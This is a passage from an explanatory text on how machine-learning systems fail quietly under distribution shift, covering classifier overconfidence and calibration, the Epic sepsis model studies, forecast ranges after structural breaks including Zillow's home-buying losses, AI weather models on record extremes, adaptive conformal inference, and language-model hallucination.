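The features don't necessarily help either. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an image network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The dogs' features largely overlapped with the cats' because training hadn't required the network to tell cats from dogs. Adding a fourth class for "other" messages would help the bank with the kinds of message it thought to include, but Li and colleagues argue that an extra class doesn't solve the general problem.

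The 90% threshold is useful, but it still lets through wrong labels, even for familiar classes. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection*, applied the same kind of rule to a network that recognises human actions in video and labels 86% of clips correctly. On one dataset, a threshold low enough to accept 95% of the correct labels also accepted 52% of the wrong ones. Three other confidence scores let through slightly more wrong labels.

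### Why confidence can rise far from the training data

Doubling the logits from (4, 1, 0) to (8, 2, 0) raises the first class from 94% to 99.7%. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that something similar happens as inputs become more extreme. Their theorem covers networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. The argument has four steps:

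1. For any fixed pattern of which units output zero, the whole network reduces to a linear function plus a constant. There are finitely many patterns, so the space of possible inputs divides into finitely many regions, each with its own linear function.
2. Take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$. The input moves outwards along a straight line. Because the regions are convex and finite in number, the line eventually enters one that it never leaves.
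3. In that last region, the logit for class $k$ is $\alpha\,(w_k\cdot x)+b_k$, where $w_k$ and $b_k$ are fixed. The gap between the top class and any other therefore keeps growing with $\alpha$.
4. Softmax turns a growing gap into a probability that approaches 100%.

The proof fails if two classes tie for the steepest growth, which is very unlikely in a normally trained network.

Hein and colleagues also tested this by multiplying the pixel values of random noise images until a network classified them with 99.9% confidence. For a network trained on handwritten digits, the median multiplier was only 1.5. For three other networks, the median was between 8 and 28.

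The theorem doesn't apply directly to photographs, because pixel values have a maximum and the multiplied images exceed it. On photographs of unfamiliar things, confidence fell, but not by enough. A network trained on ten classes of animals and vehicles had an average confidence of 95% on new pictures of those classes, 80% on pictures of house numbers and 74% on pictures of classrooms. Giving all ten classes equal probability would have meant a confidence of 10%.

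The numbers in a loan application have no such natural maximum. If a faulty import records incomes in cents, \$40,000 becomes 4,000,000. The argument also works when only one field grows, provided the network weights that field differently for different classes in the last region. Logistic regression, a simpler method common in banks and hospitals, behaves the same way because its score is linear everywhere. Models made of decision trees don't, because their output stops changing once an input passes the outermost split, though their confidence at that point may already be too high.

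Temperature scaling, a common fix, divides all the logits by a constant $T$, chosen to make confidence match accuracy on data held back from training. With $T=2$, logits of (8, 2, 0) become (4, 1, 0), and confidence falls from 99.7% to 94%. But an input with logits of (16, 4, 0) still gets 99.7% confidence after scaling, so no fixed $T$ stops confidence from rising as the logits are scaled up.

Hein and colleagues had more success training the network to give low confidence on noise. This cut the average confidence on house numbers from 80% to 26%, but left it at about 74% on classrooms, which look more like ordinary photographs. They concluded that only a different network design could remove the problem entirely. One older design, the radial basis function network, gives nearly equal probabilities to all classes when an input is far from every training example.

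### Calibration when familiar things look different

Most changes are less extreme than a multiplied image. When a camera gets dirty or a supplier changes its product codes, for example, the true answer is still one of the known classes. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, measured how well several methods kept their calibration under such changes. They distorted images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. In Criteo, a dataset recording whether users clicked on 37 million online adverts, they replaced a growing share of the category codes with random ones.

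Their main measure, expected calibration error (ECE), groups predictions into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{s}\frac{|B_s|}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}(B_s)-\text{confidence}(B_s)\big|$$

$|B_s|$ is the number of predictions in bin $s$, and $N$ is the total. An ECE of 10 points could mean that a classifier is 90% confident on average and right 80% of the time. The table gives the median over all the altered versions of each dataset, followed by the upper quartile, which a quarter of the versions exceeded.

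| Calibration error, in percentage points | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Criteo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 12.7 / 28.8 | 10.2 / 16.4 | 9.7 / 13.5 |
| With temperature scaling | 4.9 / 18.0 | 7.2 / 12.9 | 11.3 / 14.9 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 3.7 / 11.0 | 3.2 / 5.3 | 10.0 / 14.1 |

An ensemble averages the probabilities of several networks that started training from different random parameters. It did best on both image collections, and five networks gave most of the benefit, using about five times as much computation as one. On the advert data, the ensemble ranked adverts better than the ordinary network did, but its calibration was slightly worse. Temperature scaling, which is designed to improve calibration, made it worse on that data. Every method lost calibration as the changes grew stronger, and good calibration on the original test data usually didn't carry over to the changed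 data.

Ovadia and colleagues also trained classifiers on the DNA of ten classes of bacteria and tested them on a mixture of those ten and 60 others. Even with the best method, which was again the ensemble, fewer than 65% of the labels given with at least 90% confidence were right.

Li and colleagues later argued that ensembles and related methods can't be expected to solve this second problem, because they measure doubt about which known label is right, not about whether any of them is. Ten networks trained only on cats and dogs may all label an aeroplane a dog. This is compatible with the 2019 results, in which ensembles reduced overconfidence about new classes without removing it. An ensemble is therefore a reasonable choice for a hospital worried about blurred scans, but weaker protection against a disease that was missing from the training data.

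### When the condition becomes rarer

A classifier's alarms can also become less reliable when every patient looks familiar. For example, a hospital test for an infection might raise an alarm for 80% of infected patients (its sensitivity) and 10% of uninfected patients (its false-positive rate), which makes its specificity 90%. Then the prevalence, the share of patients who are infected, falls from 10% to 2%, while infected and uninfected patients look the same as before, a change known as a pure label shift.

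| Per 1,000 patients | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms for infected patients | 80 | 16 |
| Alarms for uninfected patients | 90 | 98 |
| All alarms | 170 | 114 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 47% | 14% |

Nurses used to find an infection behind nearly half of the alarms, and now find one behind one in seven. But the alarm rate has only fallen from 17% to 11.4%, which a manager might take for a quiet month. Sensitivity and specificity haven't changed, so a quality report that lists only those two figures would show no problem.

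Under pure label shift, the hospital can work out the new prevalence without waiting for diagnoses. Call the alarm rate $a$, the sensitivity $s$, the false-positive rate $f$ and the unknown prevalence $\pi$. Alarms come from infected and uninfected patients, so $a=s\pi+f(1-\pi)$, and therefore

$$\pi=\frac{a-f}{s-f}=\frac{0.114-0.10}{0.80-0.10}=0.02$$

The hospital can then correct each patient's probability by converting it to odds and multiplying by the ratio of the new prevalence odds to the old, here $(0.02/0.98)/(0.10/0.90)=0.184$. A patient with a calibrated score of 50% had odds of 1, so the corrected odds are 0.184, or a probability of 15.5%. The hospital may then want a higher threshold for alarms.

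The method depends on $s$ and $f$ staying the same. Suppose the prevalence is 2%, but a wave of flu gives uninfected patients similar symptoms and doubles the false-positive rate to 20%. The alarm rate rises to 21.2%, and the formula gives a prevalence of 16%, eight times the true figure. The alarm rate alone doesn't reveal the error, because the formula gives an impossible prevalence only when the alarm rate is below 10% or above 80%.

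Small samples also make the estimate imprecise. With 1,000 patients, chance variation in the alarm rate gives the estimate a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, which is large compared with a prevalence of 2%. With 10,000 patients, the standard error falls to about half a point. Errors in the original measurements of $s$ and $f$ add to this uncertainty, and the formula becomes useless as $s$ and $f$ approach each other. The best check on all these assumptions is a sample of patients with confirmed diagnoses.

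### The Epic sepsis model

The most closely studied hospital classifier of this kind is the first sepsis model from Epic Systems, a US supplier of electronic health records. Epic developed the model, a logistic regression, on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on the records of 27,697 University of Michigan patients, who had 38,455 hospital stays. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The model's AUC was 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance and well below what Epic had reported.

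Epic replied that a higher threshold, which reduces false alarms, would suit attending physicians and nurses. That addresses the number of alarms but doesn't explain the AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. A better explanation for part of the gap is that the two sides counted different things as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the study's authors says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considers too imprecise to define sepsis or its onset.

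The pandemic then changed the patients. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the model's alerts in four health systems from November 2019 to April 2020, with at most one alert per patient per day. They compared the weeks three weeks before and three weeks after each system's first COVID-19 case:

| | Three weeks before | Three weeks after |
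|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported too many of them. The share of patients with alerts had risen partly because hospitals had cancelled planned operations and sent healthier patients home. If none of the missing patients would have caused an alert, their absence alone would have raised the share to about 14%. The rest of the rise came from additional alerts, which may have been false alarms or correct warnings about very ill people. The study didn't measure which. A hospital that put the new alert rate into the prevalence formula would have inferred a surge in sepsis, although nobody had measured the model's error rates for COVID-19, a new disease.

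Epic released the first version of its sepsis prediction model in 2018 and a second in 2022. The second is built from decision trees, and each hospital system can tune it on its own records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 organisations still had the first, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

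The study covered 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems between 2023 and 2025, with the old version running silently in the background for comparison. All four health systems had tuned the new version locally. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. With thresholds set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the new version's alarms were correct, about twice the old version's share. These figures exclude patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available. At Michigan, those patients made up 30% of sepsis cases.

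The differences between hospitals didn't follow the simple prevalence example. MetroHealth in Cleveland had the lowest rate of sepsis, 2.2%, but 20% of its alarms were right, compared with 13% at Michigan, where the sepsis rate was 5.9%. MetroHealth's alarms were right more often because its false-positive rate was 4%, compared with 17% at Michigan. The threshold that caught 60% of cases ranged from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get a very different number of alarms.

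### Poor transfer and change over time

The study behind the low AUC reported in 2021 found poor transfer, meaning that a model which looked good on its developer's data did badly at another hospital under another definition of sepsis. The result is often cited as an example of a model that got worse, but the study can't show that because it had no earlier measurement from Michigan for comparison. Its data also ran only from December 2018 to October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021), so they began within about a year of the model's release and ended before the pandemic.

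The alert counts from 2020 show a change over time in the model's output, not its accuracy. The old version's AUC of 0.65 to 0.84 in 2023–2025 shows no sign of further decline since 2019, although the later study used a different definition of sepsis and mostly different hospitals.

The method of evaluation can change a model's measured accuracy more than several years would, even on the same patients. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the second version without local tuning on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. They first used one score per stay, which was the highest in the eight hours before onset for sepsis patients and the highest of the whole stay for everyone else. By this measure, the model had an AUC of 0.86, and 14.5% of its alarms were right. When they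 evaluated its predictions every hour for whether sepsis would follow within eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62 and the share of right alarms to 4%, or about 24 false alarms for each correct one. The hourly evaluation is closer to what a nurse faces when an alert appears. A hospital that wants to know whether its model is becoming less accurate has to repeat the same measurement on its own patients, with the same definition of sepsis.

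## Forecasting systems: how forecasts and their error ranges fail after a break

A forecasting system usually bases its error range on how wrong its earlier forecasts were. After a structural break, the economists' term for a regime shift in a series of figures, those earlier errors are a poor guide to the new ones. The system keeps producing forecasts, often with error ranges as narrow as before.

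### From past values to a range

Suppose the imaginary bank also forecasts, at the end of each month, how much customers will withdraw from all its cash machines in the next one. Exponential smoothing, one of the simplest methods, works like this:

1. The software keeps a running estimate of monthly withdrawals, say \$20 million, and uses it as the forecast.
2. When the month's total arrives, the software moves the estimate part of the way towards it. With a weight of 0.2, a total of \$21 million raises the estimate to \$20.2 million.
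3. The software stores the error of every forecast.
4. For a 90% range, it adds the 5th and 95th percentiles of the stored errors to the new forecast.

If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of \$1 million, this comes to

$$\hat y_{t+1}=\hat y_t+0.2\,(y_t-\hat y_t),\qquad \text{range}=\hat y_{t+1}\pm 1.645\,\sigma$$

or about \$1.6 million either way. Better forecasters add seasons, trends and outside predictors, and some neural networks compute the percentiles directly. They all have to assume that next month's error will come from the same distribution as the past ones, since next month's error doesn't exist yet. The range has 90% coverage, meaning that it contains 90% of the true values, only while that assumption holds.

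### Three kinds of break

The level can jump, as when a rival bank closes its branches and withdrawals rise permanently by \$2 million a month. The first forecast after the break is \$2 million too low on average, and the range covers only 36% of outcomes. Nearly all the outcomes outside the range are above it, which makes this break fairly easy to recognise. The smoothing rule also corrects the error, but slowly, because it closes only a fifth of the remaining gap each month. After three months the forecast is still about \$1 million too low, and after six about \$0.5 million. A larger weight would speed this up, but it would also make the forecast respond more to random ups and downs in normal times.

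Volatility can also change while the level stays put. If rumours about the bank send customers to the machines in some months and keep them away in others, the standard deviation of the errors might triple to \$3 million. The forecasts are still right on average, so a report of the average error shows nothing. But a 90% range now needs to reach \$4.9 million either way, and the software still prints \$1.6 million. With $Z$ as a standard normal variable, the coverage is

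$$\Pr\!\left(|Z|<\tfrac{1.645}{3}\right)=\Pr(|Z|<0.548)\approx 0.42$$

So a "90%" range contains 42% of the outcomes. If the software takes its percentiles from the last 60 errors, then half a year after the break only six of those errors come from after it.

Finally, the relation between a predictor and the outcome can change, which is a form of concept shift. Suppose the bank forecasts withdrawals as 25% of the wages paid into its customers' accounts. Then local shops start to accept contactless cards, and the true share drops to 20%. In a typical month with \$80 million of wages, the forecast is \$4 million too high. The bank notices and subtracts \$4 million from every forecast, which fixes the average month. But in December, when bonuses bring wages to \$100 million, the forecast is still \$1 million too high, and in a quiet month with \$60 million it is \$1 million too low. The average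 error is now close to zero, although the model still uses the wrong percentage. Plotting the errors against wages would reveal the problem.

### How many misses it takes to notice

One miss means little, because a sound 90% range misses one outcome in ten on average. Five or more misses in ten forecasts would be strong evidence that the range is no longer sound. If misses are independent, a sound range would miss that often only 0.16% of the time, compared with about 80% of the time after the standard deviation has tripled. This test works well, but it takes ten months when outcomes are monthly.

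An operator who forecasts hourly electricity demand an hour or so ahead can compare ten forecasts with actual demand in the course of a day, and so can see a break within that day. A forecast of next winter's demand can't be checked until next winter, no matter how often the software updates it.

The bank can shorten the wait by looking at the size of its errors as well as their number. If nothing has changed, an error of more than \$3 million (three of the old standard deviations) should occur in 0.27% of months, or about once in 31 years. After the break, errors that large occur in 32% of months, so the first one arrives after about three months on average. Real errors tend to include more extreme values than a normal distribution does, so false alarms would come more often than once every 31 years.

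### Zillow's home-buying programme

Zillow, a US property website, also bought houses, renovated them and resold them through a programme called Zillow Offers. The price it could afford to pay for each house depended on a forecast of its resale price some months later. On 2 November 2021, Zillow announced that it would close the programme and cut about a quarter of its staff. In its third-quarter results, Zillow Group (2021) wrote down the value of its houses by about \$304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices".

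According to Fortune (2021), Zillow then held about 9,800 houses and expected to lose between 5% and 7% across those and another 8,200 it had agreed to buy. An error of that size would not be surprising for one house. If 10,000 price forecasts each had an independent error of 7%, the errors would mostly cancel and the average error would be about 0.07%, but errors don't cancel when the whole market differs from the forecast by 5%. An error range for a single house is a poor measure of this risk, since the loss on the portfolio depends on how far the errors move together. Forecasts can be too high across the market even if prices don't fall, because a forecaster that extends a period of fast growth will overshoot when growth slows.

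The size of the loss also depended on business decisions. Michigan Public (2021) reported that Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the quarter and sold only 3,032. The programme's revenue was more than six times that of a year earlier, but the wider segment missed its revenue target. Zillow Group said this was mainly because it lacked the capacity to renovate and resell houses fast enough. Renovation delays expose a house's owner to price changes for longer. Even after noticing the error, Zillow expected to lose another \$240 million to \$265 million in the fourth quarter, mostly on homes it had yet to buy.

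The write-down is direct evidence of forecast errors, since Zillow had paid more for the houses than it later expected to sell them for. But the results don't include the original forecasts or their ranges, so an outsider can't tell whether the ranges were too narrow or managers bought too many houses despite them. Barton's explanation is also convenient for the company. Both causes probably contributed, because a 5% error on a few hundred houses would not have led Zillow to close the programme.

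### When a forecast changes the outcome

Acting on a forecast can change the outcome it predicts. For example, a large home buyer such as Zillow may push up local prices with its own purchases, and those sales then enter the data it uses to forecast the next price. Zillow's results don't show whether this happened.

Acting on the bank's forecast can perpetuate an error, because withdrawals stop when a cash machine is empty and the records miss any unmet demand. If the logistics team loads the \$60,000 that the software predicted but customers want \$75,000, withdrawals match the forecast exactly, and the software uses \$60,000 as the true level of demand in its next forecast. The bank could stop the error from repeating by loading extra cash into a few randomly chosen machines and comparing their withdrawals with the forecasts.

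Acting on a forecast can also make a good one look bad. If a city forecasts 500 flood casualties, evacuates the district and has three, the forecast may still have been a good estimate of what would have happened without the evacuation. To judge it, the city needs a record of what it did as well as what it predicted. A model trained on such outcomes without that record could learn to predict few casualties from severe floods even when nobody is evacuated.

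### AI weather models and storms stronger than any they have seen

Weather is a cleaner test because forecasts don't affect it. Traditional forecasts come from physics-based models, which solve equations for the motion of the atmosphere. AI weather models are trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather based on observations and a physical model, to predict the next state of the atmosphere from the current one. They run far faster than physics-based models and now match or beat them on many measures of average accuracy.

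Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested what happens when a storm is stronger than anything in the training data. They used FourCastNet, an early AI weather model that was relatively cheap to train, and prepared five versions of its 1979–2015 training data:

- the full data;
- the data without any period in which air pressure in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa), which removed roughly all storms of Category 3 to 5;
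- data of the same reduced size, but with all those strong storms kept;
- two versions without the strong storms of one ocean basin, either the Western Pacific or the North Atlantic.

Sun and colleagues trained five models on each version of the data, 25 in all, and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. Lower pressure in a tropical storm means stronger wind, and they counted a storm as Category 5 if its pressure in ERA5 stayed below 970 hPa for at least twelve hours. The models trained on the full data and those trained with a random quarter of it removed forecast these storms fairly well, though they somewhat underestimated their strength. The forecasts of the models trained without strong storms barely went below 980 hPa. When a forecast started from a storm already stronger than the limit, these models predicted that it would weaken.

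These models scored about as well as the others on global weather, weaker storms and storm tracks. Sun and colleagues describe a model that predicts a moderate hurricane instead of a devastating one, "giving no signal that its forecast is inaccurate". A forecaster who checked only the usual global scores would have had no reason to distrust the model.

The models did better when their training data included strong storms from other regions. Those trained without strong Western Pacific storms still predicted that every test storm there would intensify, and for three of 13 they did about as well as the models with full data. Deep low-pressure systems outside the tropics, which were in every model's training data, didn't help, probably because different physical processes drive them. An event that sets a local record may therefore not be unprecedented for such a model if something similar has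 happened elsewhere. Sun and colleagues tested only one model. They expected newer ones to share the weakness but didn't test them.

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested three newer AI models: GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. They collected every case in 2020 in which the temperature or wind at a place broke its record for that month, including 162,751 heat records. Over all weather, the AI models mostly had smaller errors than the main physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), but the physics-based model was better on the records at almost all lead times. The AI forecasts of these records were too mild, and the error grew with the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if the models had a soft upper limit.

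Two replies appeared in October 2026. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) point out that the growing error doesn't prove such a limit. The models that Zhang and colleagues tested give a single forecast, and training on squared error pushes it towards the average of the possible outcomes. Someone who predicts 3.5 for every roll of a die makes the smallest possible squared error on average, but is 2.5 too low on every six. Likewise, even a perfect forecast of the average will look too moderate if it is judged only on days that turned out extreme. It would be fairer to test whether a forecast gave the extreme outcome enough probability.

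Van Velthoven and colleagues therefore tested four AI models that produce ensembles, or sets of possible futures, against ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. They scored forecasts of land temperature and wind in 2022 with a measure that penalises both missed records and false alarms. Two days ahead, the AI models were 18% to 34% better on heat records and 34% to 41% better on cold records. Three of the four were also better on wind, and the fourth was 29% worse. Ten days ahead, the advantage on heat records shrank to between 2% and 10%.

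For heat far beyond the old record, the advantage looked even larger, but only 28 cases remained, some possibly from the same heatwave. On a measure that covers only the records that occurred, the forecasts of Google's WeatherNext 2 were 18% worse than the physics-based ones for those 28 cases. WeatherNext 2 scored better overall because it raised fewer false alarms, while the physics-based ensemble predicted such heat about eight times too often. When Van Velthoven and colleagues compared the forecasts with ECMWF's own estimate of the weather instead of ERA5, three of the four AI models generally lost their advantage at the edge of the heat record. The other reply, *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026), reports that AI ensembles beat ECMWF's on heat extremes, including record-breaking ones, in every region, and that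 measurements from weather stations confirm this.

These results weaken the conclusion that AI models can't forecast records. They are weaker evidence against the result from Sun and colleagues, because that study removed all similar storms from the training data, while a model tested on a local record from 2022 may have learned from comparable heat elsewhere. Nobody in this exchange repeated the removal experiment with the newer ensembles.

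The newer models are very good at predicting the tracks of storms that do resemble earlier ones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that Google's FGN gave the observed position a higher probability than ECMWF's ensemble did for about 90% of 41 tropical cyclones in 2025. But the peak winds FGN forecast were still too weak, and its ranges had calibration errors. The US National Hurricane Center first used AI models in its live forecasting that year, in an Atlantic season with three Category 5 hurricanes. *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's model slightly beat the Center's official Atlantic track forecasts from 12 to 72 hours ahead.

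Unusual tracks may be harder to forecast. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather beat physics-based models on tracks overall but did worse on rare sudden turns. In *AIFS-TC*, Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues (2026) added a simple correction for weak winds to one of ECMWF's AI models, which made its forecasts of storm intensity competitive with the best operational ones. An operator can correct a known bias like this one with little effort if it stays the same in the next storm.

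### Pretrained forecasters and structural breaks

Businesses increasingly have a similar option for forecasting sales, prices and demand. A time-series foundation model learns from a large and varied collection of series. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) explains that the model then forecasts a new series from its past values, without re-estimating the model's parameters. Forecasting a series without training on it is called zero-shot forecasting. *t0* (2026), written by the developers of one such model, reports that the best of these models now beat models tuned for the task on public benchmarks.

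A pretrained model could help after a break because it uses the newest values as soon as they arrive, while an ordinary model has to wait for someone to re-estimate it. Its training data may also have included similar jumps in other series. It still can't react until the first value after the break arrives. Jetwiriyanon (2025), in *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting using Time Series Foundation Models*, tested three pretrained models, Chronos, TimeGPT and Moirai, on economic series with few data points and structural breaks. They matched or beat the leading models that use several economic series at once. They lost accuracy during rapid shocks, as other models do, but recovered faster than classical ones. Tests on past data can overstate a pretrained model's accuracy if its training data included the same years, so a buyer should ask when that data ends.

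The benefit also depends on the series. *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?* (2025) found that zero-shot accuracy depended heavily on how closely the statistical properties of the new series matched those of the pretraining data. A break can suddenly worsen that match. *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (Laglil, Pracca and colleagues, 2026) found that further training on the series in question consistently improved accuracy, but right after a break, nearly all the available training data are from before it. A separate problem arises when the user sets a predictor to a value the model hasn't seen, as when a bank wants to forecast withdrawals at a fee it has never charged. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026) is a benchmark for this problem.

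### A range that adjusts itself

If nobody can say in advance when a break will come, the range can at least respond to its own misses. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, propose a rule for this that works with almost any forecaster. For the bank, it would go as follows:

1. Choose a target miss rate $\alpha$, here 10%, and start a working miss rate $\alpha_1$ at the same value.
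2. Take the sizes of the stored errors, ignoring their signs, and find the size that a share $1-\alpha_t$ of them don't exceed. The range is the forecast plus or minus that amount.
3. When the outcome arrives, record $\text{err}_t=1$ if it lies outside the range and 0 if it lies inside.
4. Update the working rate and go back to step 2:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma\,(\alpha-\text{err}_t)$$

The step size $\gamma$ sets how strongly the range reacts to each hit or miss. With Gibbs and Candès's value of 0.005 and a working rate of 10%, a miss lowers the rate to 9.55% and slightly widens the next range, while a hit raises the rate to 10.05% and slightly narrows it. Nine hits cancel one miss, so the rate stops drifting only when one outcome in ten is a miss.

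Gibbs and Candès tested the rule on daily forecasts of how much 12 companies' share prices would move. They show four in detail, which they chose because a fixed rule clearly failed on them. One was the US mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive ranges kept close to 90% coverage in every case, measured over windows of 500 trading days. Coverage measured over so many days can stay close to 90% despite a bad fortnight, since ten misses in a row would lower it only from 90% to about 88%.

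The rule comes with a guarantee that needs no assumption about the data. The working rate can never move far outside the interval from 0 to 1, because below 0 the range becomes infinitely wide and can't miss. Hits and misses therefore have to balance in the long run, and after $T$ forecasts

$$\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t-\alpha\right|\le\frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{T\gamma}=\frac{0.905}{0.005\,T}=\frac{181}{T}$$

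The limit on the miss rate is 100% or more for the first 181 forecasts, so it excludes nothing, and it is still 46% after 500. Actual results are usually much better than this worst case, but the rule can still be slow, as the example of the tripled standard deviation shows. If all the stored errors date from before the break, the working rate has to fall from 10% almost to zero before the range is wide enough. That takes about 50 forecasts, and about 25 of them miss, compared with five if the range had been sound.

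| How often outcomes arrive | Time to adapt (about 50 forecasts) | Time until the guarantee is within 1 percentage point (18,100 forecasts) |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly | 2 days | 2 years |
| Daily | 7 weeks | 50 years |
| Monthly | 4 years | 1,500 years |

A larger step speeds this up but makes the range unstable. With $\gamma=0.05$, three misses in a row lower the working rate from 10% to 5.5%, then 1%, then −3.5%. A negative rate makes the range infinite, which is no use to the person who has to load the machines.

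*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls the guarantee "weaker" than the usual one because it holds only on average over the whole stream of forecasts. Ranges that are too wide in calm months and too narrow in a crisis can still contain 90% of outcomes overall. The rule also adjusts only after outcomes arrive, so for forecasts a year ahead the bank needs a fallback rule that doesn't depend on the range.

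## Generative systems: why wrong output looks like right output

An adaptive forecasting range must be updated regularly with actual outcomes, but the imaginary bank rarely finds out whether its customer-service assistant was right. The assistant produces false sentences the same way it produces true ones, so both are equally fluent.

### One token at a time

Suppose a customer asks what it costs to withdraw cash abroad. The software works like this:

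1. It splits the question, the bank's instructions and any documents into tokens.
2. The model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, often more than 100,000 of them.
3. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities. After "The fee is", the token "\$3" might get 60% and "\$5" might get 30%, with the remaining 10% spread over everything else.
4. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities. Many products first apply temperature scaling. A $T$ close to zero makes the software choose the top token nearly every time.
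5. The software adds the token to the text and returns to step 2, until the model produces a token that marks the end.

The probability of a whole reply $w_1 \dots w_n$ to a question $c$ is therefore a product:

$$\hat p(w_1\dots w_n\mid c)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\hat p(w_i\mid c,\,w_1\dots w_{i-1})$$

If the draw gives "\$5", the model continues from "The fee is \$5" as it would from any other text. The remaining words are easy to predict because grammar leaves little choice. In a reply of 12 tokens, 11 might each have a probability of 99% and the fee only 30%. The geometric mean per token is then 90%, compared with 95% for the same reply with "\$3", so both replies would look confident to anyone who checked only the average.

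The 60% for "\$3" measures how likely that wording is to follow the preceding text, given the model's training data, not how likely the fee is to be \$3. If most web pages about foreign withdrawals mention \$3, the model gives "\$3" a high probability whatever this bank charges.

Conversely, the most probable text can be wrong even when the correct meaning is more probable overall. Four correct wordings might have a probability of 15% each, or 60% in total, while a single wrong one has 25%. Semantic entropy, a method for checking single inputs, avoids this problem by comparing the meanings of several sampled replies instead of their wording.

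The bank can at least look up a fee. A reply to a customer upset about a closed branch could be good in many ways, so a person or another model has to judge it, and either can be wrong.

### Four sources of silent error

| Source of error | What has changed | Example | Is it a regime shift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention where knowledge is thin | Nothing | A court case that never took place | No, the error is there from the first day |
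| Facts that changed after training | The true answer to an old question (concept shift) | A central bank has cut its interest rate | Yes, for questions about that fact |
| New kinds of question | The mix of questions (covariate shift) | The bank launches a mortgage | Yes, if the change is abrupt and lasting |
| A provider's update | The model | The same product name now runs a new version | No, the data are as before, though the buyer's results can change overnight |

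*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) collected production failures from court documents, regulatory filings and published post-mortems, and classed 53% of 36 verifiable incidents as silent. In these cases, only an audit, a complaint or a manual review revealed the problem, weeks or months later. The figure can't be a rate for AI systems in general, because errors that nobody noticed don't appear in public records.

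### Invention where knowledge is thin

In two of Bajaj's cases that ended in legal rulings, the false text looked exactly like correct text. A New York lawyer filed a brief citing six court cases that ChatGPT had invented. Air Canada's chatbot told a bereaved passenger that he could claim a reduced fare retroactively, which the airline didn't allow, and a tribunal held the airline liable.

Such plausible falsehoods are usually called hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

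The explanation starts with the first phase of training, in which a model learns to imitate a large collection of text. Suppose a fifth of the birthdays in that collection appear exactly once, perhaps in an obituary. By an old statistical rule, about a fifth of the birthdays in further text of the same kind would belong to people whose birthdays weren't in the collection. A model that imitates the text well will also give birthdays for such people at about that rate. But it has no data on those birthdays and no pattern to derive them from, so it produces dates that only look right.

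For an idealised version of this problem, in which each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones, Kalai and colleagues prove that with at least 99% probability

$$\text{error rate}\;\ge\; r-\frac{2}{364}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-m$$

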